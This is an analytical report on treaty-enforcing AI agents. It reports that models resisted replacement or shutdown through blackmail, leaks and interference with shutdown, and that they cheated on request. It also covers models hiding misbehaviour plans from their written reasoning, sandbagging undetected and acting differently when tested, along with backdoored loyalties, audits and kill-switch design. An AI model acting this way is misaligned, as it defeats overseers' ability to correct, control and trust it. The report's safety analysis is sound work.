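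A government that can install treaty-following agents can usually remove them. The agents would make a breach slower and easier to notice, giving other members time to respond. They would also need to recognise a lawful withdrawal, or voters could never leave a treaty that an earlier government had signed. Leskelä adds that reliable commitments make both threats and promises more effective. A government could use the same technology to bind itself to disastrous retaliation.

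### Whether agents stay within their authority

The evidence so far gives governments good reason to be cautious. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which several leading models blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often despite direct orders not to. Testers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary work.

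The paper also cites experiments in which people delegated tasks to machines or to other people. The machines agreed to requests to cheat much more often than the human helpers did. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse or tell a journalist, so replacing that official with an obedient AI would remove one way that treaty violations come to light.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is more worrying than a staged test because the agents attacked a real company's systems. This evidence shows that telling an agent what it may not do is not enough to ensure that it complies, although none of it concerns agents that developers had trained to follow a treaty.

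Reading an agent's written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the agent actually reached its decision. When developers penalised models for writing down plans to misbehave, some models learned to leave the plans out and misbehave anyway. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a less sinister mismatch in the models they tested, which could describe the correct way to identify a rule of customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers.

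Governments might decide that an AI agent's reasoning does not matter as long as its answers are right, just as they accept human judges without being able to read their minds. They could test the agent on thousands of cases until both sides were satisfied, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Loyalties hidden by a builder

A state that helps build an AI enforcer might train it to overlook that state's own violations. The usual proposal is for treaty members to build the model jointly and let every member examine it and its training data. No rival governments have tried this with an advanced model. Even honest builders could miss planted training data, and *Treaty-Following AI* cites research showing that such data can corrupt a model however large the full dataset is.

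Researchers have tested audits on a small scale. In a 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, without access to its weights or training data. Treaty members would therefore need much more access than that.

Britain's AI Security Institute had less encouraging results in a similar exercise that year. Some of the models secretly performed below their real ability, and the auditors could not reliably identify them. In both exercises the auditors knew they were looking for a problem. If a national intelligence service planted a loyalty that affected only one kind of case, auditors would probably find it harder to detect.

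Each side could instead build its own AI enforcer. If both enforcers had to agree before acting, each could block action against its own state, just as each government could with its veto under MIRI's draft agreement. If either could act alone, a biased enforcer could punish an innocent rival. Having two systems would still be useful for reporting, because human inspectors could investigate wherever they disagreed.

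### Errors that both sides miss

Even a loyal AI enforcer can be wrong. If every treaty member relies on the same model, they may all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

Testing can limit this risk, but it takes many cases. If an agent makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below one in 1,000. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, each agent would make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. At that error rate, a thousand agents making 100,000 decisions each could still make up to 100,000 mistakes a year. To be equally confident of fewer than 100 mistakes, testers would need about three million error-free cases that resemble real ones.

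AI systems are getting better at legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students. The judges gave them average to superior scores, finding the writing clear but the legal analysis weaker. Newer models may well do better, though a government faces a wider range of problems than a competition covers.

Members could have several AI models check each other, but the models' opinions may not be independent. In experiments on debates between models, some changed correct answers to incorrect ones after reading the others' reasoning, even when the more capable models were in the majority. When a team of agents divides up work, each agent may also decide that its own small task is lawful, although together the tasks breach the treaty.

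The proposed remedy is to give a human tribunal the final decision. International courts already do similar work, but nobody has shown that a court could supervise AI agents making millions of decisions. The tribunal would have to mostly review appeals and random samples, and a training run might finish before it ruled. An AI system could safely be allowed to pause a suspicious run for a few days, but people would decide on any action that was harder to reverse.

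### Updating the enforcer when members disagree

AI models become outdated quickly, so members would have to replace or retrain the enforcer many times. Any update could change how it treats each member. A government that benefits from what the old version misses has a reason to reject the new one.

Members could agree on some changes beforehand, such as lowering a training threshold each year unless they voted otherwise. A tribunal could settle smaller disputes about what the treaty means. Treaties have used both methods, but not to update an AI. A member can also obstruct a tribunal. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new appeals.

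If members cannot agree on an update and the old model stays in use, it may fall behind the systems it is supposed to monitor. If the old model stops working instead, one member can end enforcement by refusing every update. A reasonable compromise would keep the old model for routine monitoring and send more cases to human inspectors until members approve a successor. Members could also run the new version beside the old one for several months and examine every case in which the two give different results.

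### AI outside the arrangement

A government could use treaty-following agents for its public work and unrestricted ones in a secret data centre. The treaty-following agents would then give other members false reassurance.

*Treaty-Following AI* expects many states to have trouble hiding large data centres, and suggests tracking these centres through electricity use and ordinary espionage, though these methods work less well on small sites. A cyberattack is also hard to trace to a particular government's agents, and that government could blame a private company.

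A box in *AI 2027* describes a stronger form of enforcement. Once most of a country's systems run the jointly built AI, those systems would search for hidden data centres and expose them. A cheating government would have to hide its data centres from the computers of its own power companies, banks and police. Nobody has tested this, and it would mean giving a foreign-approved AI access to almost everything a government does, which few governments would accept to enforce a limit on training.

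Special chips that ran only approved software would be less intrusive, but older chips would remain in private hands. Members would still need the register and site inspections that agreements without AI enforcers require.

### An enforcer nobody can switch off

*Treaty-Following AI* says that a state should be able to stop its treaty-following agents at a moment's notice, and this is part of its argument for holding the state responsible. That makes the agents safer than an enforcer nobody can turn off, which could be disastrous. But it also makes them a weak commitment, because a president whose agents refuse an order can switch them off and ask people to carry it out.

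A jointly built enforcer needs a different rule. Suppose two governments judge independently whether to stop the enforcer. Each has a 10% chance in a given year of wanting to stop it just to escape the treaty, and a 70% chance of noticing if it becomes dangerous.

| Who can stop the enforcer | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of a stop when it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Either government | 19% | 91% |
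| Only both together | 1% | 49% |

If the enforcement system might kill everyone, it seems clearly better to let either government stop it on its own. The treaty could make this power less tempting to abuse by having the same switch shut down the largest AI data centres in both countries. A government that ended enforcement could not then immediately use those sites to race ahead. The shutdown would severely disrupt hospitals and businesses, so some essential services would need separate computers that could not train advanced models.

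Engineers know how to build shutdown switches that require several keyholders, but nobody has tested one against an AI capable of running a treaty. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a shutdown in tests, occasionally even when explicitly told to allow it. The switch should therefore work through separate equipment that the AI can't control or redesign.

People must also be willing to shut the enforcer off. In *AI 2027*, the American AI avoids an open coup at first because humans could still shut it down. It makes itself so useful that senior officials can hardly imagine working without it, and they keep giving it more authority. Treaty members could guard against this dependence by turning the enforcer off for a few days each year and having human inspectors do its work.
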